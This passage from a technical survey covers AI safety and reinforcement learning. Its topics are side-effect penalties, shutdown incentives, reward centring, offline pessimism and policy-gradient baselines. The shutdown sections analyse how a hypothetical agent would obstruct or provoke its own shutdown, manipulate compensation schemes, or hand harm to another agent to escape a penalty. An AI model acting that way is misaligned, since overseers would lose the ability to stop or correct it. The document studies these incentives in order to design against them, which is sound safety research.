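| Relative reachability with inaction | Off-switch, vase |
| Q-learning without a penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

The failures match the incentives described above. The table does not fairly compare AUP with relative reachability, because the two also differed in their reference and in whether they penalised gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same choices as AUP.

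SafeLife is a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns and can destroy fragile green ones in the process. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary reward function, obtained by training a neural network to compress views of the game into one number. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximise that number, and 3.9 million learning the task under a penalty whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

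On the task with randomly spawning cells, AUP earned 111% of the reward of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, with 39% of its side effects. On an easier building task without spawning cells, it caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects. The gains were smaller on two other tasks. AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects on a task of clearing cells, and on a harder building task it caused 63% of PPO's side effects while earning less reward. A simple penalty for changing cells from their starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on those two tasks, where little changed by itself. With spawning cells, however, the agent trained with this simple penalty usually earned nothing. The starting state is therefore a workable reference only when the environment changes little by itself. AUP was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, and at higher settings the agent stopped moving entirely.

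*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for much the same reasons as earlier work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies an AUP-like penalty to language-model agents by comparing overseers' scores for a proposed action and a cautious default. But according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents when evaluating them, not when training them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, so the agent may incur almost no penalty for breaking a vase that it would never have used for anything.

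### Delayed harm and the incentive to undo it

Stepwise inaction with forecasts penalises the agent when it sets harm in motion, but gives it no reason to prevent that harm afterwards. Suppose the robot has to start a conveyor belt to fetch a parcel, which earns a reward of 1, and the moving belt will drop a vase on step 5 unless the robot stops it. Starting the belt incurs a penalty of 0.2, because the forecast now contains a broken vase. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so stopping the belt would change the forecast again and incur another penalty of 0.2. The robot therefore gets 0.8 if it lets the vase fall and 0.6 if it stops the belt.

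The inaction reference gives the opposite result. The vase stays whole in the reference world, so letting it fall incurs a penalty of 0.2 on each of six steps and brings the total reward to −0.2, while stopping the belt in time keeps the total at 1. The same incentive made the robot undo its own rescue. Undoing an effect is good if the effect was a by-product of the task and bad if it was the purpose, and none of the three references contains that information.

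The task reward can give the agent a reason to keep the vase off the belt. In the rescue task, the designer could reward every step on which the vase is off the belt, instead of rewarding its removal once. At 0.3 per step with the inaction reference, keeping the vase yields 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 and putting it back yields 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Any rate above 0.16 makes keeping it the best of the three options. If rewards are rare and the designer can't restate them in this way, the designer can instead restart the inaction reference from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase is then part of the reference, so keeping it incurs no penalty. The designer still needs forecasts at each restart, because otherwise harm already under way would become part of the new reference and escape the penalty.

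The reference could instead describe what should happen, so that the agent is penalised for departing from a good default but not from a bad one. People would then have to specify good outcomes for each environment, which a general penalty is supposed to avoid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes the reference in this literature, which is a point from which to measure impact, from a standard of performance.

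Doing nothing can still be a poor reference. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. A policy of following the road would be a better default, but is hard to define without knowing the task. Comparing each new state with the present one removes the need to define a default, but creates a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because shutting down a running agent is a very large change.

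Researchers also disagree about how much information about human values the penalty must incorporate. Measures based on lost options can rank running over a pedestrian as worse than startling a pigeon, because running over the pedestrian rules out more future possibilities. It is much less clear that these measures could rank harm to a cat against harm to several pigeons as people would. An agent may also evade a penalty by creating another agent to do the damage.

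### References that move with the agent

Some reference states make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose the robot in the rescue task replans on every step, and its reference is always what would happen if it did nothing from then on. On step 1 its best plan is to rescue the vase and put it back, which yields 0.8, whereas keeping it would yield −0.6. On step 2 the reference is that the robot leaves the rescued vase where it is. Keeping the vase now incurs no penalty and putting it back incurs a penalty of 1.4, so the robot abandons its plan.

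This gives the agent a reason to restrict its own future choices, even though it looks like an improvement. On step 1 the robot would give up to 1.4 in reward to ensure that on step 2 it puts the vase back. Using the starting state as the baseline causes the same problem if the designer redefines the "start" each time the agent plans.

The inconsistency disappears if the start stays fixed, but the agent must then track the time since the start, because the reference state depends on it. Standard algorithms assume that the current state already contains everything relevant. Stepwise inaction avoids both difficulties when its penalty is part of an ordinary reward function, because the penalty for a given action in a given state is the same whether the agent calculates it in advance or when it acts.

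### Compensation for shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) doubt that penalties can make an agent accept shutdown. A penalty for deceiving the programmers doesn't remove the motive to deceive them, so the agent still gains if it finds a kind of deception the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system in which the motive never arises.

One way to attempt this is to pay the agent, at the moment of shutdown, the value it loses by stopping. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, worked out the payment. Let V₀ be the expected return if nobody presses the shutdown button, V₁ the expected return if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. Without compensation, the agent expects

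(1 − p)V₀ + pV₁

so it gains from lowering p whenever V₀ is greater than V₁. The compensation is V₀ − V₁, and with it the agent expects

(1 − p)V₀ + p(V₁ + V₀ − V₁) = V₀

The agent's expected return no longer depends on the probability of shutdown, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The constants discussed in the previous section don't change this, because a constant that raises the value of continuing raises the compensation by the same amount.

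A fixed reward for shutting down is harder to set correctly. Soares and colleagues analyse an agent that acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. They prove that the agent will give up other reward to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if it is too high.

| First action | Value if not shut down | Chance of shutdown | Total, payment 0 | Total, payment 10 | Total, payment 15 | Total, compensation |
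|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Provoke a shutdown | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 9 |

Working normally is the agent's best option only if the payment is between 7.75 and 10.25. Provoking a shutdown could be the more dangerous failure, because an agent that can't reach its own button may deliberately cause harm so that somebody else will press it. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the payment to the most the agent could earn without a press, here 10. This works in their small model, but in a longer task the value of continuing can change. If a breakdown later cuts it to 6, a payment of 10 gives the agent a reason to seek shutdown. Armstrong's formula avoids this by calculating the compensation separately for each history up to the press.

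### Objections to compensation and some replies

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown won't necessarily cooperate with it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for a shutdown switch: the agent should want to preserve it, should not want to prevent its use and should not want to cause its use. Compensation achieves only the last two. The agent in the table will choose a way of working that happens to disconnect the button if it is worth 10.1 instead of 10. For the same reason, it won't use any resources to repair the button or to make sure that the machines it builds have one. Soares and colleagues require a solution to cover such machines, and report that no proposal they knew of met all their conditions. A compensated agent also won't prepare for an orderly shutdown, because V₁ has dropped out of its total.

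The agent may also be able to manipulate the compensation. For example, it could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to press the button unless the ticket wins. The ticket wins in every unpressed case, so if the designer estimates V₀ as the average over those cases, the agent's expected total equals the full prize, even if the ticket has only a one in a thousand chance of winning. Grouping cases by their history up to the press blocks this, because losing tickets then form their own group. But the button is certain to be pressed in that group, so there are no unpressed cases for calculating V₀.

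Armstrong warned about this division of zero by zero. He recommended making the event depend on something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change, and letting that event trigger the shutdown with very high probability. That suits random shutdowns, but a button that people press when they see something wrong can't have a fixed probability. He also warned that an agent that rewrites itself might keep its indifference to the event and still undermine its purpose, for instance by valuing defection more highly in situations where the event never happens.

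*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. In its example, a robot is meant to give wristbands to concert-goers who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human check, made 1% of the time, shows that it misjudged someone. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot's impression of their age is right two times in three. Giving a wristband and then a drink to someone who looks too young is worth about 0.99 to the robot, while refusing is worth about 0, so it gives everyone a wristband.

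The first solution replaces the actual event with a reference, which is whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. The robot can't influence this, so its expected reward for serving a drink is the probability that the visitor is an adult minus the probability that the visitor is not. That is +1/3 for someone who looks old enough and −1/3 for someone who doesn't, so the robot behaves properly. Applied to shutdown, however, this method would make the agent respond to what people would have done in a hypothetical world rather than to what they actually do. The second solution keeps real human control by counting drinks only for the 1% of visitors whom a human checks. The robot can't tell in advance who they will be, so it has to treat everyone correctly.

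Orseau and Armstrong approached the problem through the learning rule. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions on exploration. Suppose people stop a Q-learning robot at a doorway half the time. Its update for approaching the doorway uses the value of the best action there, which is to go through, so the interruptions don't lower the estimate. A rule that averaged over what happened could teach the robot to avoid the doorway. Using the best action's value corrects this bias without a compensating reward, but an agent that plans with an accurate model of its overseers would foresee the interruptions and could still gain by preventing them.

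Later results depend heavily on their assumptions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one agent design is corrigible (it accepts correction) in a broad range of model worlds that satisfy a condition on preserving the agent's reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) creates indifference by editing the model the agent plans with. Some edit always works, but the extreme edit of deleting every reward from the model also makes the agent useless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single numerical reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a class of problems in which the agent can also overwrite its own rewards.

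*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition that an agent should never cause a shutdown request, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage one. On that view, strict indifference is sometimes the wrong target, because an indifferent agent has no more reason to warn of the danger than to hide it.

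## How offsets in value estimates affect exploration and accuracy

Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task leaves the best policy unchanged but can still affect how a program learns it. Every true value rises by c/(1 − γ), while the program's initial estimates stay where the designer set them, usually near zero. The constant therefore determines whether the estimates start too high or too low, which affects the actions the program tries and how far its estimates have to move.

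### Two actions and a table of zeros

Suppose the delivery robot now works forever, and on every step it chooses between the same two deliveries, A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 2. With γ = 0.9, always choosing B is worth 2/0.1 = 20. The robot uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 and starts with both estimates at zero. It always takes the action with the higher estimate and chooses A in a tie. The table shows its first six steps with the original rewards and after the designer subtracts 3 from each reward.

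| Step | Original rewards: action | Q(A) | Q(B) | Rewards minus 3: action | Q(A) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0 | A | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.98 | 0 | B | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | A | 1.43 | 0 | B | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| 4 | A | 1.85 | 0 | B | −1.00 | −1.43 |
| 5 | A | 2.26 | 0 | A | −1.95 | −1.43 |
| 6 | A | 2.65 | 0 | B | −1.95 | −1.85 |

With the original rewards, the first delivery lifts Q(A) above zero, so the robot repeats A forever and never learns that B is better. With the lower rewards, the first delivery pushes Q(A) below zero, so the robot tries B next. It goes back to A whenever Q(B) drops below Q(A). Once Q(A) falls below −10, the new value of always choosing B, the robot always chooses B.

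Adding a constant makes the first problem worse. Suppose the robot has settled on A but occasionally picks an action at random. With the original rewards, Q(A) levels off at 10, and Q(B) overtakes it after four random tries of B. With 3 added to each reward, Q(A) levels off at 40, and Q(B) overtakes it after six.

Subtracting 3 from each reward has exactly the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting both estimates at 30. With the higher start, the first delivery would lower Q(A) from 30 to 29, and every later estimate would be 30 above its counterpart in the table. Researchers call such a start "optimistic initial values". At γ = 0.99, subtracting even 0.5 from every reward is equivalent to starting every estimate 50 higher.

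### Shaping as a choice of initial values

This equivalence is a special case of a result that Wiewiora published in 2003 and De Asis and colleagues use in their work on centring. Take two Q-learning programs with the same experience. The first receives potential-based shaping with potential Φ and starts from the estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On every step, both compute the same error:

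r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a) = r + γ max Q₂(s′, a′) − Q₂(s, a)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two programs' estimates, and Q₂ = Q₁ + Φ. This gap never changes, and Φ is the same for every action in a state, so both programs rank the actions in the same order. Adding c to each reward corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ), as long as the designer corrects the last reward in a task that ends.

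The result assumes a fixed potential and a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Part of the argument still holds for a neural network, because adding a fixed constant to the network's output does not change its gradients. But optimism about untried actions may not last as it does in a table, where each estimate stays high until the program tries that action. A network uses the same weights for many states and actions, so an update that lowers the estimate for a familiar action can also lower the estimates for untried ones.

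### Reward shifts as an exploration method

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, tested whether the effect holds in practice. They first used a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting a constant from each reward made Q-learning find the goal much faster, and Q-learning with the shifted rewards outperformed a standard method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states. Their derivation assumes that adding a constant b to each reward changes every value by b/(1 − γ), which is not true in a maze that ends at the goal. The best policy stays the same there only because a penalty on each step also favours the shortest route.

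They also found that random network distillation, an exploration method that rewards the program for visiting unfamiliar states, can make untried actions look worse. The bonus is never negative, and early in training it is close to its maximum almost everywhere, so it acts as an upward shift. On five exploration tasks, a deep Q-learning program (DQN) with the bonus always did worse than DQN alone. When 1 or 1.5 was subtracted from the bonus, DQN with the bonus did better than DQN alone.

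For simulated robots, Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same stored experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. This method beat TD3, the widely used algorithm it extends, in all five environments. It also beat three unshifted networks in most of them, which suggests that the gain did not come only from having more networks. The researchers had no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

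### Separating the level from the differences

A large offset also makes values harder to estimate accurately. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell's work in 1962. In a continuing task where the long-run average reward r(π) does not depend on the starting state,

v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

The first term is the same for every state, so only the other two can help the program choose between actions. The second term, the differential value, measures how much more or less total reward the program collects by starting in s instead of in an average state. The third is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

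In one example, three states form a loop. Moving from the first to the second earns 3 and the other two moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. As the discount factor approaches 1, the gap between the highest and lowest state values stays close to 2, while the term common to all three values grows without limit.

| γ | Common term | Best state | Worst state | Gap as a share of the common term |
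|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,001.00 | 999.00 | 0.2% |

Errors of 1% in the estimates would hardly matter at γ = 0.8, but at γ = 0.99, such errors in opposite directions could hide the whole gap between two values. A program that learns each value separately also has to relearn the same large offset for every state.

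Reward centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward, leaving only the small relative values. The simplest estimate is a running average of the rewards received. This works with on-policy data, but with off-policy data it converges to the average reward of the policy that collected the data. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, while the running average settled at about 0.5. That error of 0.25 shifts every value by 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and by 25 at γ = 0.99.

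Their preferred version, value-based centring, updates the average with the same error δ that corrects the values:

δ = r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

The constant η sets how fast r̄ changes relative to the values. If the errors are positive on average, the rewards are higher than the current estimates imply, and part of the correction goes into r̄ instead of into each value separately.

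In a queueing task, the program accepts or rejects jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8 as servers become free. Late in training, its highest action values averaged 26.57 without centring and 0.12 with it at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.999, they averaged 1,434 and 0.51. Ordinary Q-learning learned more slowly at high discount factors, but the centred version did not. The researchers also added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which left the best policy unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, while the centred program behaved almost identically. Because the average reward r̄ absorbs the added constant, centring should also cancel most of the exploration that a designer hopes to gain from a reward shift. A designer who wants both centring and that exploration would have to use optimistic initial values.

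### Larger continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated these tests on a larger scale. They adapted 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games so that they never ended. Where the simulator still reset a fallen robot, they treated the reset as an ordinary step with a penalty and counted the rewards that came after it.

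Adding 100 to every reward worsened performance for almost every combination of algorithm and robot task. The researchers subtracted the 100 before scoring and measured each result as an improvement over random actions. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the shift removed 93% of the improvement for DDPG, 96% for TD3, 55% for SAC and 70% for PPO. On a humanoid robot, DDPG, TD3 and SAC did worse than random. Subtracting 100 from every reward did similar damage. Optimism therefore can't explain the whole effect, since the two shifts move the initial estimates in opposite directions relative to the true values. Both shifts require the networks to learn an offset of 10,000 in magnitude at γ = 0.99.

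With value-based centring, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to such offsets. Centring also improved performance when no offset was added, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO across the 15 robot tasks. SAC's average is misleading because one swimming task improved by 2,273%, while the other 14 improved by an average of about 7%. DQN improved by about 11% on the Atari games. The researchers reported the best setting for each method, and centring had extra settings to choose from, so some of the smaller gains may reflect more tuning.

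Two results differ from the earlier study. High discount factors still reduced final performance in many tasks, though much less than without centring. The simple running average, despite its theoretical flaw, also helped off-policy algorithms, but less than the value-based method did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) adds that updating r̄ with ordinary errors averaged over a batch can make value-based centring unstable in deeper networks. Defining the error differently reduces this instability.

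### Centring in tasks that end

In an episodic task where every step until the goal earns −1, plain centring makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good. Correcting the last reward avoids this, but the proof assumes that the subtracted constant is fixed, while a centring algorithm keeps changing its estimate as it learns.

De Asis and colleagues handle the moving estimate by treating it as part of the value function. They write each value as a relative part plus a single number b that all states and actions share:

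V(s) = V_Δ(s) + b

Substituting this into the usual error gives

δ = r − (1 − γ)b + γV_Δ(s′) − V_Δ(s) on an ordinary step

δ = r − b − V_Δ(s) on the last step

The program then adds αδ to the relative value and ηαδ to b. The amounts subtracted from the rewards, (1 − γ)b and b, have the same form as the correction that also works without discounting. Changing b during training does not change the task, because b is just another parameter in an estimate of the original values.

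In a neural network, b is a bias unit, an input that is always 1 and has its own weight. Naik and colleagues said that centring was different from adding such a unit, partly because the unit's weight does not generally converge to r(π)/(1 − γ). De Asis and colleagues agree that centring differs from the usual final layer, which has a separate bias for each action, but show that it matches one shared bias with its own step size. A formula from Wan and colleagues shows that value-based centring does not generally converge to r(π)/(1 − γ) either, which narrows the disagreement further. With a table of n states, value-based centring removes a fraction ηn/(1 − γ + ηn) of the average value. For the three-state loop at γ = 0.99, this leaves an offset of 3.2 out of 100 if η is 0.1 and 25 if η is 0.01.

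De Asis and colleagues prove that the method converges when it evaluates a fixed policy with a linear value function, provided the other inputs cannot reproduce the bias unit. A full table breaks this condition, because raising every entry by 1 has the same effect as raising b by 1. The total values are still well defined, but their split between b and the table depends on η and the starting point.

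The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners and γ = 0.9. In one version, every step earned −1, while in the other, the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. On average over 100 runs, centring led to many more completed episodes in the first version and made little difference in the second. The researchers had expected this because values vary more in the first version. Along the shortest route, they range from about −8.5 at the start to −1 beside the goal, compared with 0.17 to 1 in the second version.

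Results on the first grid also suggest that initial estimates can be too optimistic. No value there is above zero, so a table of zeros is already optimistic. Without centring, the program has to lower its estimates one by one before it stops trying poor actions, whereas a negative b lowers them all together. More exploration would have helped on the sparse grid, but centring does not provide it.

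De Asis and colleagues then tested streaming learning, in which a program learns from each step once and stores nothing. Over 30 runs per game, centring improved a streaming version of Q-learning on four of five small Atari-like games and made no difference on Breakout. They also tested an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together, on five simulated robots. Centring clearly helped on Ant and HalfCheetah and did no harm on the other three. It also helped on a reaching task they modified to give a reward of −1 per step. They tuned η for each comparison, and with η near zero the method is almost the same as the original, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that centring is safe without tuning.

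### When pessimism outweighs the reward

In offline learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Optimism about untried actions is dangerous here because the program never gets the experience that would correct it. Sun and colleagues found that a positive reward shift, which makes the program pessimistic about untried actions, improved two offline algorithms, while a negative shift made them worse. In the hopping robot test, the positive shift may also have helped by rewarding the robot for staying upright.

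Most offline algorithms include some form of pessimism, such as a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this pessimism can matter more than the reward. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. Several algorithms still learned to make a hopping robot move forward without falling. Some of the resulting policies did better than those that had produced the data, and a few beat policies trained with the true rewards.

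For example, suppose each recording of a walking robot stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards. The true reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.9. The algorithm assigns a low value to any situation the data do not cover.

| Reward label on each step | Stay upright for ever | Fall on step one, unknown valued at −20 | Fall on step one, unknown valued at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
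| 1 (true) | 10 | −17 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −18 | −4.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | −10 | −19 | −5.5 |

With strong pessimism, staying upright is best under all three labels, but with weaker pessimism, falling is better under the reversed label. The result with strong pessimism depends on the data after a fall being missing. Li and colleagues removed the final steps of falls from the hopping and two-legged walking data when they used wrong rewards. If the data had marked a fall as the end of the episode, its future value would have been a known zero, and falling would have returned −1 instead of −10 under the reversed label.

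Their theory generalises this point. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, provided its policy stays, over the long run, in situations the data cover. If every policy that meets this constraint also does well on the true reward, the reward labels hardly matter. Copying the recorded actions does not have the same effect, because an action that is common in the data may lead to situations that the data soon stop covering.

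Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, and the failures fit this explanation. In the HalfCheetah data, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so survival does not distinguish good running from bad, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than reproduce the recorded behaviour. They also did worse than agents trained with true rewards on hopping and walking data from a wide mix of policies, which contained many ways to survive. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since CQL, a popular one, failed almost completely on the walking robot with wrong rewards.

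Later applied studies give mixed results. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reversed some or all of the labels used to train a controller on patients' preferences, and performance fell significantly only when all were reversed. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), by contrast, better labels noticeably improved driving policies. Simple labels were good enough in easy scenes but not when pedestrians were harder to see. Harder scenes may leave more bad policies within the data, as Li and colleagues' account would predict, or they may need more precise labels.

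A good offline score therefore does not show that an algorithm has learned from its rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training it with zero, random and reversed rewards. If the best possible score is 100 and the worst of these three runs reaches 80, the data and the algorithm's pessimism account for at least 80 points without correct rewards.

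## When subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy update unchanged

Subtracting a baseline from the return leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged if the action comes from the policy being differentiated and the baseline does not depend on that action given the state. Engineers often break one of these conditions, sometimes on purpose, and in each case a short formula gives the resulting error.

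### Why the baseline cancels

REINFORCE multiplies G − b by the direction ∇ log π(a | s), so the baseline contributes −b ∇ log π(a | s) to each update. Leaving out the minus sign, the average of this contribution over the actions is

Σ π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s)

= b Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

= b Σ ∇π(a | s)

= b ∇ Σ π(a | s)

= b ∇1 = 0

The first line uses the first condition, because it weights each action by the probability that π gives it. The second line moves b outside the sum, which is only possible if b is the same for every action. The third uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π/π. The last two lines hold because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

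Suppose the delivery robot at the junction continues with probability 0.9. Its direction factor is +0.1 after continuing and −0.9 after stopping, so for any b

0.9 × b × 0.1 + 0.1 × b × (−0.9) = 0

The push after stopping is nine times as large, but the robot stops only a ninth as often as it continues.

The proof requires little else of the baseline, which can vary from state to state, be random or predict the reward poorly. When a program samples several answers to one prompt, the baseline for one answer can also depend on the others, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. In a task with many steps, the argument applies to each step separately, and the baseline for a step can depend only on what happened before that step's action.

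A baseline can differ from the average reward without changing the expected policy update, though this is easy to miss. In 1998 Marbach and Tsitsiklis warned that any such baseline adds a bias proportional to its distance from the average reward. Weaver and Tao pointed out that the factor of proportionality is a sum of terms that are all zero, so the bias is zero.

### The baseline with the least variance

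Since every valid baseline gives the same average, a designer can choose the one with the least scatter. Write g for ∇ log π(a | s) and |g| for its length. The total variance of the update is

E[(G − b)² |g|²] − |E[(G − b) g]|²

The second term is the squared length of the average update, which does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives

E[(G − b) |g|²] = 0, so b* = E[G |g|²] / E[|g|²]

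The best baseline is an average of returns weighted by squared gradient length. The value function is the unweighted average, and the two are equal only if returns and squared gradient lengths are uncorrelated.

For the robot that continues 90% of the time, the squared length is 0.01 after continuing and 0.81 after stopping. Multiplying these by the probabilities of continuing and stopping gives 0.009 and 0.081. The return for stopping therefore counts nine times as much as the return for continuing, which gives Dayan's baseline of 1.08. The table shows the change in θ at a step size of 1.

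| Baseline | Change after continuing | Change after stopping | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.180 | −0.900 | +0.072 | 0.324 |
| 1.72 (value function) | +0.008 | +0.648 | +0.072 | 0.192 |
| 1.08 (least variance) | +0.072 | +0.072 | +0.072 | 0 |

The best baseline removes all the variance here only because there are two actions with fixed returns. With more actions or random rewards, some variance remains.

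Weighting by |g|² makes little difference in Weaver and Tao's long tasks with a discount factor close to 1, because |g|² comes from a single action and most of the rewards that follow are too distant to be correlated with it. In general, though, the average reward can be a suboptimal baseline, as Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter showed in 2004.

Language-model researchers mostly use the average reward anyway. *KL for a KL* (2026) calls the value function the canonical choice, while *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) notes that the mean reward is widely used although it is not optimal. One practical reason is that the weighted average requires the length of each sample's individual gradient, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. An error in the baseline adds only variance, so the simple average is usually good enough.

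### When the baseline depends on the action

If the baseline is b(s, a), it can't move outside the sum, and its average contribution no longer disappears. The true gradient is then

E[(G − b(s, a)) ∇ log π(a | s)] + Σ b(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

The second term is the correction that the ordinary update leaves out. Under the coin-toss policy, forecasts of 2 for continuing and 0.5 for stopping gave the robot an average change of −0.175 instead of +0.2. For two actions, the correction is p(1 − p) times the difference between the forecasts, here 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Adding this to −0.175 gives the correct 0.2. Designers want action-dependent baselines because, with perfect forecasts, the ordinary update is always zero and the correction supplies the whole gradient without any scatter.

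The sum is easy to calculate for a handful of actions, but not when the action is a steering angle or the forces on a dozen joints. Two methods avoid it. Q-Prop, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a baseline that is a straight-line approximation to a learned Q function. Suppose the policy draws a steering angle a from a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². The direction factor for m is (a − m)/σ², and for a baseline with slope k

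E[k(a − m) · (a − m)/σ²] = k

The correction is simply the slope, which the program can read off the learned function.

Liu and colleagues generalised this in 2017 with Stein's identity, a form of integration by parts. For a normal distribution it gives

E[b(a) · (a − m)/σ²] = E[b′(a)]

where b′ is the slope of the baseline at a. The baseline can now be curved, because the program averages its slope over sampled angles. With b(a) = a², for example, the correction is 2m. Both methods keep the average update correct whether or not the learned function is accurate, though a later re-examination questioned whether the action dependence caused their reported gains.

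### A baseline and a bootstrapping critic

Many programs learn an estimate of the value function, called a critic, and use it in two places at once. The weight on the update becomes

r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. The last term is an ordinary baseline, so errors in it cancel. The middle term replaces the rewards still to come, a practice called bootstrapping. The next state s′ depends on the action, so errors in this term do not cancel.

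Suppose the critic is too low by 1 in both of the robot's states, with an estimate of 0.4 at the junction instead of 1.4 and 1 in the corridor instead of 2. With actual returns and the junction estimate as a baseline, the average change under the coin-toss policy is still +0.2. With bootstrapping, the weight is 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.5 for continuing and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for stopping, and the average change is

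0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.025

so the robot learns to stop. The same offset applies to both states, but stopping ends the task, where the value is a known zero, and only continuing leads to a state with a wrong estimate. Designers often accept this bias because one estimate scatters much less than a long sequence of random rewards.

### When the data come from another policy

Language-model training often breaks the first condition. A program may reuse answers from an older version of the model, or keep generating answers while training continues. Han and Hu add that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical model parameters.

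Let μ be the policy that produced the data. The baseline now contributes

−b Σ μ(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

and there is a standard name for this sum. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ, π) = Σ μ log(μ/π) measures how far π has moved from μ and is zero when they are equal. Only the part −Σ μ log π depends on π's parameters, so the baseline's contribution is exactly

b ∇KL(μ, π)

Because the update is gradient ascent, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the data and a negative one pulls it towards the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) states this result. When π equals μ, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the term disappears, as the original proof requires.

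Suppose μ chooses between continuing and stopping with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), π has probabilities (0.9, 0.1), every reward is zero and b = 1. There is nothing to learn, yet the average change in θ is

0.5 × (0 − 1) × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) × (−0.9) = +0.4

One average update at a step size of 1 raises the probability of continuing from 90% to about 93%, and further updates keep raising it. With b = −1, an average update at the same step size lowers the probability to about 86%, which is closer to the data.

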